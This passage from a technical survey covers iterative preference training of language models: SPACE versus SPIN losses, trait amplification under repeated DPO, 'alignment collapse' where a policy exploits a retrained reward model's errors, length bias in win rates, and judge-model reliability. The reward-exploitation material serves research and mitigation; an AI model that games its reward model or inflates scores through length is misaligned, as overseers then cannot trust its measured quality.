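$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big)$$

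where $y$ is the dataset's answer and $y'$ is the model's. The difference from SPIN is easy to see with numbers. Like DPO, SPIN gives the same loss for ratios of +2 (the dataset's answer) and −1 (the model's) as for −1 and −4. The SPACE loss is 0.44 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, because in the second case the dataset's answer has become less probable than before.

When the two answers are identical, the SPACE loss is lowest at $r = 0$, where it equals 1.39. If the model made that answer more probable, raising $r$ to 2, the loss would rise to 2.25. The loss therefore pulls the model back to where it was. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution matches the dataset's distribution and that training stays at that solution once it reaches it.

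In tests on Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, SPACE's scores remained stable over repeated rounds, while SPIN's declined. SPACE's largest reported gains include a rise from 37.7 to 46.0 percent on GSM8K and from 23.6 to 35.9 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Training with SPACE on 50,000 dataset answers also beat supervised fine-tuning on 200,000.

Other groups have kept the SPIN loss and changed the generated answers instead. Wang and colleagues describe one method that samples from a mixture of past models and another that filters the samples before training. None of these changes raises the limit set by the dataset, though SPACE makes it safer to keep training near that limit.

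### Restarting or continuing the weights

Repeated training can also strengthen habits that have little to do with quality. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* deliberately gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or cynicism about people, and tested whether training on their own outputs strengthened it. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100 on 12 questions. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

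With SFT, traits usually stayed the same or faded. One optimistic model became more optimistic when the first training set had 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait disappeared within six rounds. Ten repeats of the 24-example run, using new random seeds and the same first model, all failed to reproduce the increase. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats reproduced it. In a related experiment, models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, and traits grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs.

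Preference training was different. In the DPO experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each round worked as follows:

1. The latest model answers a set of prompts, and these answers become the chosen ones.
2. The initial model, which never had the trait, answers the same prompts, and its answers become the rejected ones.
3. DPO trains either the latest model or a fresh copy of the initial model on these pairs. The model that training starts from is also the reference.

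When each round continued training from the latest model, optimism and the mystical tone grew under a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. When each round restarted from the initial model, these traits mostly did not grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large number of preference pairs, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

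A trait can become much more common when each round continues training the previous round's model. If 10 percent of a model's answers show the trait, the odds are 1 to 9, and a round that triples the odds raises the share to 25 percent. If the next three rounds build on that model and also triple the odds, the share rises to 50, 75 and 90 percent. If each round instead restarts from the original model, tripling the odds gives 25 percent every time. In practice, the chosen answers also change from round to round, so the share can still grow with restarts, but each round has to produce the whole increase from 10 percent.

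The experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the reference model matter more, because both change together. Restarting keeps the reference at the initial model, while continuing moves it forward, which loosens the KL penalty's limit on the total change. A run that continued from the latest weights but kept the original reference would separate the two effects.

Most models amplified by continued DPO still wrote coherent answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but their style deteriorated. In one example, the mystical model's sentences had shrunk to short, repetitive phrases by the fourth round. Amplification was rare in SFT but did more obvious damage, and one optimistic model ended up writing little besides lucky emojis. Amplification is therefore harder to notice in continued DPO, where a model can change a great deal and still seem to work.

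Unlike most self-generated preference training, this setup has no labeller to judge the answers. It always marks the newer model's answer as preferred, whatever its quality. This rule is meant to represent users who consistently prefer the latest version of a product, and it is almost the opposite of SPIN's, which always rejects the model's own answer. When a labeller compares two answers from the same model, a trait that both share largely cancels out. It grows only if the labeller favours it or something that happens to accompany it. Length is one such trait, and it often increases from round to round.

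The results show how continued training can compound a consistent bias in the labels, but they don't show that ordinary self-rewarding amplifies every habit. As a simple precaution, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* recommends limiting the number of DPO rounds that build directly on one another and tracking traits that human raters are likely to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

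SynPO restarts training from the initial model every round and still raised the win rate over four rounds, though it also relied on a reward model and a separate improver. In the CREAM experiments, plain self-rewarding continued from the latest weights each round, and no run tested whether restarting would have prevented the decline.

### Alignment collapse with a retrained reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that training can also fail when a separate reward model, retrained on fresh human preferences in every round, replaces unreliable self-labels. The policy (the model being trained) writes the answers that the reward model trains on next, so it influences its own future labeller, which standard training ignores.

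Gauthier and colleagues describe a loop that leads to what they call alignment collapse. The reward model overrates some kinds of poor answer, and the policy learns to write more of them. These answers then dominate the data for the next reward model. If retraining doesn't fully correct the error, the policy exploits it further, leaving fewer and fewer good answers for the reward model to learn from.

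The process can be modeled as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first and takes into account how the reward model will respond. The gradient of the policy's full objective then has two parts. The first is the usual gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, called the steering term, accounts for how the policy's answers will change the reward model's parameters and therefore its future scores. Standard methods leave out the steering term.

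Computing that term exactly is too expensive for a neural network, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation. If the reward model learns to predict a true quality score $U$ by minimising squared error, the corrected reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters $\phi$. The correction reduces scores that would soon fall if the reward model were retrained on accurate labels. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 8 when its true quality is 5, and gives another answer 7, which is correct. Standard training prefers the first. If $\gamma$ times the last factor is 0.5 for both, the corrected rewards are 8 − 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 and 7, so training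 with the correction prefers the second.

The formula requires the true quality, which is unknown in practice. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from two successive reward models. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the earlier model probably overrated it, and if retraining raised the score, the earlier model probably underrated it. Like CREAM, lookahead uses successive labellers, but it relies on the direction in which the scores moved rather than on whether the rankings agree.

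The first test used an artificial problem with ten numerical variables and a known best solution. Standard training moved towards the best solution and then drifted away from it, while the corrected version reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality score, and a larger reward model improved standard training substantially. A better labeller may therefore prevent much of the problem without changing how the policy is trained.

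The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. A small separate network served as the reward model, but only its final scoring layer was trainable. A frozen Llama-3.2-1B took the place of human annotators. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained by SFT on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the final models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA:

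| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| Lookahead correction vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |
| Correction with true preferences vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8 |

The first result is the most impressive but the least practical. That version consulted the simulated annotator when choosing among the eight answers, and standard training did not, so the extra information alone could explain much of the gain. Lookahead is the fairer comparison, and its lead is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small, with a win rate of 52.5 percent counting ties as half a win.

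In these comparisons, the correction produced better answers than standard training under the same conditions, but they didn't test whether standard training had collapsed, which would require comparing its final model with earlier ones. The theory assumes that the reward model always has a single best set of parameters, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge isn't true for large neural networks.

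The main obstacle to using lookahead with self-generated preference data is that the model has no outside evidence for correcting its scores. Lookahead works because each new reward model has learned from outside preferences, so a falling score is evidence that the old score was too high. When a model labels its own answers, its scores change only because it has trained on its own earlier labels, so a falling score might reflect either a corrected mistake or a new one.

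## Longer answers and the length bias in the scores

Answer length often grows from round to round. In the Self-Rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, answers to the AlpacaEval instructions averaged 1,092 characters for M1, 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. The raw win rate doubled over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of this improvement. Their paper appeared before Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled (LC) win rate, so it doesn't show how large that part is.

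Small models trained with a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of Iterative DPO on OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, with Starling-RM-34B as the main labeller. The average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4 Turbo's. Liu and colleagues complain of meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. One long answer they print, on why the moon is visible by day, includes the false claim that a full moon is "almost as luminous as the sun".

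### Why answers get longer

Labellers tend to prefer longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 Turbo write concise, ordinary and detailed answers, then scored them with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The implicit reward also tends to favour longer answers. In the first round of DICE, Chen and colleagues found that the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Taking the best and worst of 16 samples widens such a gap, because the answers with the highest and lowest rewards also tend to be among the longest and shortest.

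Self-grading also favours longer answers, perhaps because the five-point marking scheme rewards comprehensive answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, even the meta-judge preferred longer judgements, so the software discarded pairs whose chosen judgement exceeded a length limit. Once a labeller favours long answers, each round of training makes them more common in the next round's samples.

The DPO loss may add to the effect, because the log-probability ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

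$$\rho(y) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Making every token 1 percent more probable adds about 1 to the summed log-probability of a 100-token answer and about 5 to that of a 500-token answer. The implicit reward includes this sum, so the same increase per token raises the reward more for a longer answer. When the chosen answer is the longer one, training can therefore widen the margin with smaller changes to each token's probability.

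Summing log-probabilities over tokens probably doesn't fully explain the longer answers. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, which should remove the advantage of length. Yet when Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several losses over repeated rounds in *AIPO*, SimPO produced much longer answers than the others.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the similarity of self-generated answers is part of the cause. They measured an average similarity of 0.86 between the chosen and rejected answers when Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote both, compared with 0.64 for the answers in UltraFeedback, which several other models wrote. The model's own two answers were also almost equally probable. They think such similar answers are hard for the labeller to rank, and that DPO then pushes the model too hard to separate them.

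In one of their experiments, which used the same prompts and the same labeller (PairRM) throughout, training on the model's own answers gave an average length of 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623 for training on UltraFeedback's answers. The raw win rate was 8.8 points higher with the model's own answers, but the LC win rate was only 2.9 points higher. The experiment didn't vary similarity separately, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that when two answers say nearly the same thing, the labeller may have few differences other than length to judge.

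### Correcting for length when making the pairs

The least intrusive remedy leaves the loss alone and changes which answers form a pair. The rule in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with nearly equal scores as equally good. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, and $q$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1, then

- the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least $(1-q)S_{\max} + q\,S_{\min}$
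- the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $(1-q)S_{\min} + q\,S_{\max}$.

Suppose the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $q$ is 0.1. Any answer that scores at least 4.7 can then be the chosen one, so a 1,600-character answer that scores 4.75 replaces a 2,400-character answer that scores 4.8.

With this rule, average length barely changed over four rounds of self-grading, from 1,943 characters to 2,005. To test it, the experimenters repeated the fourth round with different tolerances:

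| | LC | Raw | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fourth round | 34.9 | 34.6 | 1,967 |
| No length rule ($q = 0$) | 34.7 | 36.1 | 2,063 |
| $q = 0.1$ | 35.5 | 35.4 | 2,005 |
| $q = 0.3$ | 35.8 | 32.0 | 1,806 |

The tolerance controls length as intended, but the LC win rates are too close to show that it improves the answers. The test also understates the effect of removing the rule, because every run started from a model that had already trained with it for three rounds.

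In DICE, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the implicit reward before ranking the answers:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\alpha$ is the penalty per character. If $\alpha$ were 0.001, a 1,500-character answer with an implicit reward of 0.6 would score −0.9. A 1,200-character answer with a reward of 0.4 would score −0.8, so the shorter answer would rank higher.

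The software searches for the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. Changing $\alpha$ only reorders existing answers, so the search needs no extra training runs. For Zephyr-7B it found 0.023, which cut the difference from 1,031 characters to −21. The chosen answer can still be the longer one in individual pairs, since the search balances only the average.

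Chen and colleagues tested the penalty over one round, once with new pairs only and once with original UltraFeedback pairs making up half of the data:

| Penalty | Data | LC | Raw | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | New pairs | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | New pairs | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | New pairs | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |
| None | Half original | 15.9 | 19.1 | 2,600 |
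| 0.023 | Half original | 19.0 | 17.7 | 1,848 |
| 0.046 | Half original | 14.9 | 10.8 | 1,185 |

Zephyr's LC win rate was 12.7 before this round, so training on only new pairs without a penalty hardly improved it. The penalty accounts for almost all of the LC gain in that setting. It also raised the raw win rate, even though the answers became shorter. Doubling the penalty lowered both win rates.

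### Changing the loss

Liu and colleagues put the penalty into the loss. Their length-regularised DPO adds the difference in length, now counted in tokens, to the usual margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.02. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the second term is +1, as though the model already preferred that answer to some extent. At the start of training, the pair's gradient weight is σ(−1) = 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter therefore have more influence on training.

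The first round used ready-made answers and no penalty, because Liu and colleagues wanted answers of about 2,000 characters, the typical length for top models on AlpacaEval. The penalty applied from the second round on.

| | LC | Raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first round's data | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
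| Iterative DPO with penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

With the penalty, the final answers averaged 2,045 characters, almost exactly the length of GPT-4 Turbo's. Liu and colleagues conclude that their 7-billion-parameter model performs on par with GPT-4, but it won only 20.7 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against an older version of GPT-4. The later rounds raised both AlpacaEval win rates by about 20 points but did not improve the Arena-Hard score. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7 percent after the first round to 65.8 after the third. The penalty solved the length problem, but much of the remaining improvement may be specific to AlpacaEval.

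Shen and colleagues avoid penalising length directly. Let $s$ be the log-probability that a model gives the chosen answer minus the one it gives the rejected answer, written $s_\theta$ for the model in training and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. In this notation the ordinary DPO loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}}]\big)$. AIPO gives the reference model's opinion extra weight, set by a constant $a > 0$, and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer:

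$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta - (1+a)\,s_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big) - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

At the start of a round the two models are identical, so the gradient weight in the preference term is $\sigma(a\beta s_{\text{ref}})$. With $a\beta = 0.05$, for example, the weight is 0.73 if $s_{\text{ref}}$ is +20 and 0.27 if it is −20. Pairs on which the reference model agrees with the labeller therefore get more weight. This also favours shorter answers, because longer ones tend to be less probable. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between an answer's length and its log-probability. The correlation between $s_{\text{ref}}$ and the length difference within a pair was −0.47, so the new loss overlaps with a length penalty but is not equivalent to one. Without the SFT term, the new loss made both answers in a pair less probable.

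The benefit depended on the model. The comparison below is with SPPO, which used the same prompts and the same labeller:

| | LC | Raw | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO | 38.8 | 39.9 | 2,066 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO | 46.2 | 45.3 | 1,977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SPPO | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, AIPO | 29.6 | 37.8 | 2,423 |

Llama improved on both win rates with slightly shorter answers. With AIPO, Mistral's raw win rate was 6.8 points higher but its LC win rate was only 1.1 points higher, and its answers were longer. With ordinary Iterative DPO, Shen and colleagues observed that stronger starting models generally have less trouble with length, and that two versions of Mistral-7B had severe trouble. Length control may therefore matter most for the weaker small models.

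### How far length moves the scores

A change of prompt is enough to show how much AlpacaEval rewards long answers. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer with as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. Nothing else about the models changed:

| | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Standard: raw | Standard: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
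|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points, more than most papers claim to gain from several rounds of training. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate varied by about 10. The correction removed almost all the variation for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 it reduced the range only from 15.2 points to 12.1. On average, variation relative to each model's score fell from 25 to 10 percent.

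Some of the remaining movement may be deserved, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. Some could also come from the regression, which estimates the effect of length from differences among one model's own answers. If nearly all of them are much shorter than the opponent's, the length term is almost the same for every instruction, and the regression can't easily distinguish it from the model's general ability. The penalty that keeps the length coefficient small then tends to make the regression attribute the effect to ability.

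That penalty is still needed to limit how much a model's score can be raised by cutting its worst answers down to a few characters. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent. The LC win rate was 25.9 percent without the penalty and 12.2 percent with it, so the cuts still raised the score.

They also tested two simpler corrections. One averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer with the win rate where it is shorter. This score varied more with the verbosity prompts than the LC version did, and the same trick raised it by 40.8 points. The other divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. The trick raised this score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the LC version, but it varied more with verbosity and is harder to interpret because it is no longer a true win rate.

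### When the right length is unclear

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that developers can still tune the LC win rate through length. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then ran AlpacaEval with different limits. The model's LC win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent. Sampling error could explain some of that 6-point gap, since it is between the lowest and highest of several scores, but many papers report a smaller advantage for a new method.

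The paper argues that many questions have no single correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read the answer. The paper proposes stating a word limit in the prompt. For each AlpacaEval instruction, the limit is the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers, and any answer over the limit loses automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49 percent of prompts.

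Preference pairs can teach a model to obey a length limit in the prompt, whereas a fixed length penalty shortens all its answers. If the chosen answer in an existing pair is the longer one, the software adds a limit that only the shorter answer meets and reverses the label. In a second copy of the pair, it adds a limit that both answers meet and keeps the original label. The pretrained Llama-3-8B had a violation rate of 6 percent after training on these pairs and the originals, compared with 58 percent after ordinary DPO.

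### Opponents of the same length

Another approach compares answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five sets of opponent answers, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with the opponent's answer from the same range, so it doesn't need a regression to predict what the judge would prefer if the lengths were equal.

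Hu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, written under three prompts: one for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and a "quality enhancement" prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic. Both people and GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with the standard opponent and with one of matched length. The figures are win rates:

| | People, standard opponent | Judge, raw | Judge, LC | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
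|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The LC win rate differs from people's verdicts by 24 points for the concise answers and 17 for the quality-enhanced ones. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence of inherent problems with the LC method, but people like detail too, and the LC win rate is designed to remove the effect of length. People's verdicts at matched length are a fairer standard, and the LC figures differ from those by about 6 points for the concise answers, 2 for the detailed ones and 10 for the quality-enhanced ones. The last error is the most serious because the quality-enhanced answers score no better than the standard ones on LC win rate, while people preferred them even over equally long answers.

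Length matching has its own weaknesses. A range of 200 words is wide, especially at the short end, where an answer of 20 words can be compared with one of 190. The quality of GPT-4 Turbo's answers may also change with their length, since the model may pad an answer to reach 800 words or omit something important to stay under 200. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing answers to a given length can alter their quality.

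The method gives a useful estimate of how much DPO gains from length. Hu and colleagues compared the Tülu 2 models before and after ordinary DPO, which lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 204 to 283 words on average. Its win rate rose by 4.7 points against the usual opponent and by 3.2 points at matched length. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gains were 6.5 and 5.1 points. Roughly 70 to 80 percent of these two models' gains therefore remained after matching. The reduction is within sampling error for each model, but it appeared at all three sizes tested, including 70 billion parameters. The Tülu 2 models didn't go through repeated rounds of training on their own answers, which can increase length much more.

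### Length that useful content earns

A better answer often needs more words, so length shouldn't be treated as pure bias. Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with a measure of entropy and which generally grows with length.

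Their experiments suggest that GPT-4 Turbo doesn't favor an answer just because it is longer. An answer repeated three times won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than ordinary ones. Asking for relevant detail raised the win rate. With the quality enhancement prompt, Llama-3-70B's win rate rose from 34.3 to 56.5 percent.

On this view, the LC win rate removes too much. If a model wins because its longer answer covers a point that the opponent missed, the regression attributes part of that win to length. Length penalties in training have the same drawback, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length isn't the same as verbosity. They suggest training a reward model to detect verbosity and penalising that instead.

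This defence of longer answers is limited because an entropy measure doesn't capture whether information is true or whether the user wanted it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the user asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred the long answer but people preferred the short one.

### Reading raw and LC win rates together

Raw and LC win rates can point in different directions after the same training. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with eight preference losses. They used the first version of AlpacaEval, with Davinci-003 as the opponent. The experiment compares losses and doesn't involve repeated rounds. Five of the nine models show the pattern:

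| | Raw | LC |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.9 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 34.4 | 15.0 |
| AOT | 35.9 | 15.0 |
| APO-hinge-Softplus | 34.1 | 12.7 |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0 | 17.1 |

AOT compares the rewards of all chosen answers with those of all rejected answers instead of comparing them pair by pair. The two APO losses adjust the chosen and rejected answers separately. Six of the eight losses raised the raw win rate, but only APO-hinge-zero raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

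Yao and colleagues suggest that very small models learn the simple rule that longer answers are better because they can't learn subtler patterns. They didn't test larger models, so this is a guess. The raw win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so most of the differences between losses could be due to chance. The largest gap between the raw and LC win rates, about 16 points, also existed before any preference training. The model they started from already wrote much longer answers than Davinci-003, and training changed that advantage only slightly.

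Yao and colleagues' explanation for the success of APO-hinge-zero is also doubtful. This loss ignores an answer once its implicit reward has moved far enough in the right direction. They propose that easy pairs, in which the longer answer usually wins, therefore stop affecting training early. But they report that the model rarely reached this threshold at the value of $\beta$ they used.

Readers also need the average answer length to interpret a pair of win rates. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters. If a model's answers are about that long, its raw and LC win rates should nearly agree, as they do for Liu and colleagues' final model. If the raw win rate rises from one round to the next while the LC win rate stays flat, the most likely cause is longer answers. SPA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes close to this pattern when compared with DPO: its raw win rate is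 9.5 points higher, but its LC win rate is less than a point higher. If the LC win rate rises while the raw win rate falls, the answers have probably become shorter without becoming much worse.

These rules are less reliable when answers are far longer than the opponent's. The LC formula hardly distinguishes an extremely long answer from a moderately long one. In the re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization, the correction raised the score of the model with the longest answers, when it should have lowered it. Liu and colleagues' model without a penalty had an LC win rate of 45.5% with answers of about 5,600 characters, although it did worse on Arena-Hard than the model after one round of DPO.

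### MT-Bench and length

MT-Bench doesn't correct for length, even though its grading prompt asks the judge to consider level of detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* names two chat benchmarks that do, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench. The paper also adds word limits to MT-Bench's opening questions, but this creates a separate test that reports win rates and doesn't adjust the original score.

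Longer answers don't always get higher grades. The model Liu and colleagues trained without a length penalty scored 6.41 on MT-Bench, down from 6.59 before training, even though its AlpacaEval answers had become four times as long. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 189 words per answer and scored 7.45 after ordinary DPO. After training that included pairs with word limits, it averaged 275 words and scored 7.54, but the difference in score is well within sampling error. In the Self-Rewarding experiment, the MT-Bench score rose while AlpacaEval answers more than doubled in length, and we can't tell from the score how much of the rise came from length.

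## How reliable the judge models are

A win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 or a grade on MT-Bench is useful only if the judge's verdicts resemble people's. The first evidence that they do came with MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues had six models, from the pretrained LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answer the benchmark's 80 questions, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

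Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one of the people, give the same verdict on a random question. For the first turn, the results in percent were these:

| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 85 | 66 |
| People and other people | 81 | 63 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 33 |

Later papers usually quote the column without ties, which leaves out 36 percent of the votes behind the GPT-4 figure. Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's verdict to people who had disagreed with it. Those people called the verdict reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 percent.

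GPT-4 can agree with people more often than people agree with each other and still not be a better judge. Suppose each person sides with the majority on 90 percent of questions, independently of the others. Two people then agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with any one person 90 percent of the time. Such a judge is a good measure of popular taste, but it is wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

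### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Much of the agreement between judge models and people comes from pairs with an obvious winner. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly 100 percent of votes when one model was far stronger than the other, but on only about 70 percent when the two were close in quality. Versions of a small model from successive rounds are usually close, and so are two answers sampled from the same version.

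People also find close pairs difficult. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers judged 400 pairs of answers from four families of open models. They gave the same label to 66.5 percent of the pairs, counting a tie as a label. On the pairs where they agreed, a panel of four judge models matched their label 57 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have matched it 42 percent of the time.

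Newer judges hardly improve on GPT-4's original result. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the MT-Bench votes, and all of them agreed with people on 79 to 85 percent of pairs without ties. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

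Agreement of 85 percent on MT-Bench reportedly amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48, which would mean the raw figure greatly overstates a judge's ability. But with two equally common outcomes, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The lower value probably includes ties, since 66 percent agreement, with 33 percent expected by chance, gives a kappa of 0.49.

MT-Bench votes partly reflect taste, which limits how well any judge can predict them. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from pairs in which one answer is objectively right. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known solutions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, several times each. Where some attempts were right and others wrong, they paired one of each, which gave 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can tell little from their style about which is correct.

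Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on these pairs too. Six of them show how little the MT-Bench figure says about harder material:

| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 |

Frontier judges have nearly solved JudgeBench, but many published results on self-generated preferences rely on GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o as judges. Frontier judges also score lower on harder tests. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested whether judges could find faulty steps in difficult reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, on a measure that rewards both catching wrong steps and accepting sound ones.

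The original JudgeBench scores were lower. GPT-4o got 56.6 percent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 40.9 percent and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini 80.9 percent at its highest setting. Tan and colleagues asked each judge for two verdicts, with the answers in swapped order, and counted conflicting verdicts as errors, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25 percent. Their description of GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing is therefore too harsh, and Llama's score below 50 percent doesn't mean that it tends to prefer wrong answers.

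Overall, the judges were about as accurate at judging pairs as at solving the same problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent of the problems and judged 56.6 percent of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64 percent on both. The two rates differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88 percent of the programming problems but judged only 64 percent of the programming pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging maths than at solving it.

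Models had particular trouble recognizing their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9. A model that grades its own answers always has this handicap. A small reward model may do better. One built on Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer in 62.3 percent of the original pairs, although it scores each answer separately and so can't lose points for inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changes.

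### Position and length

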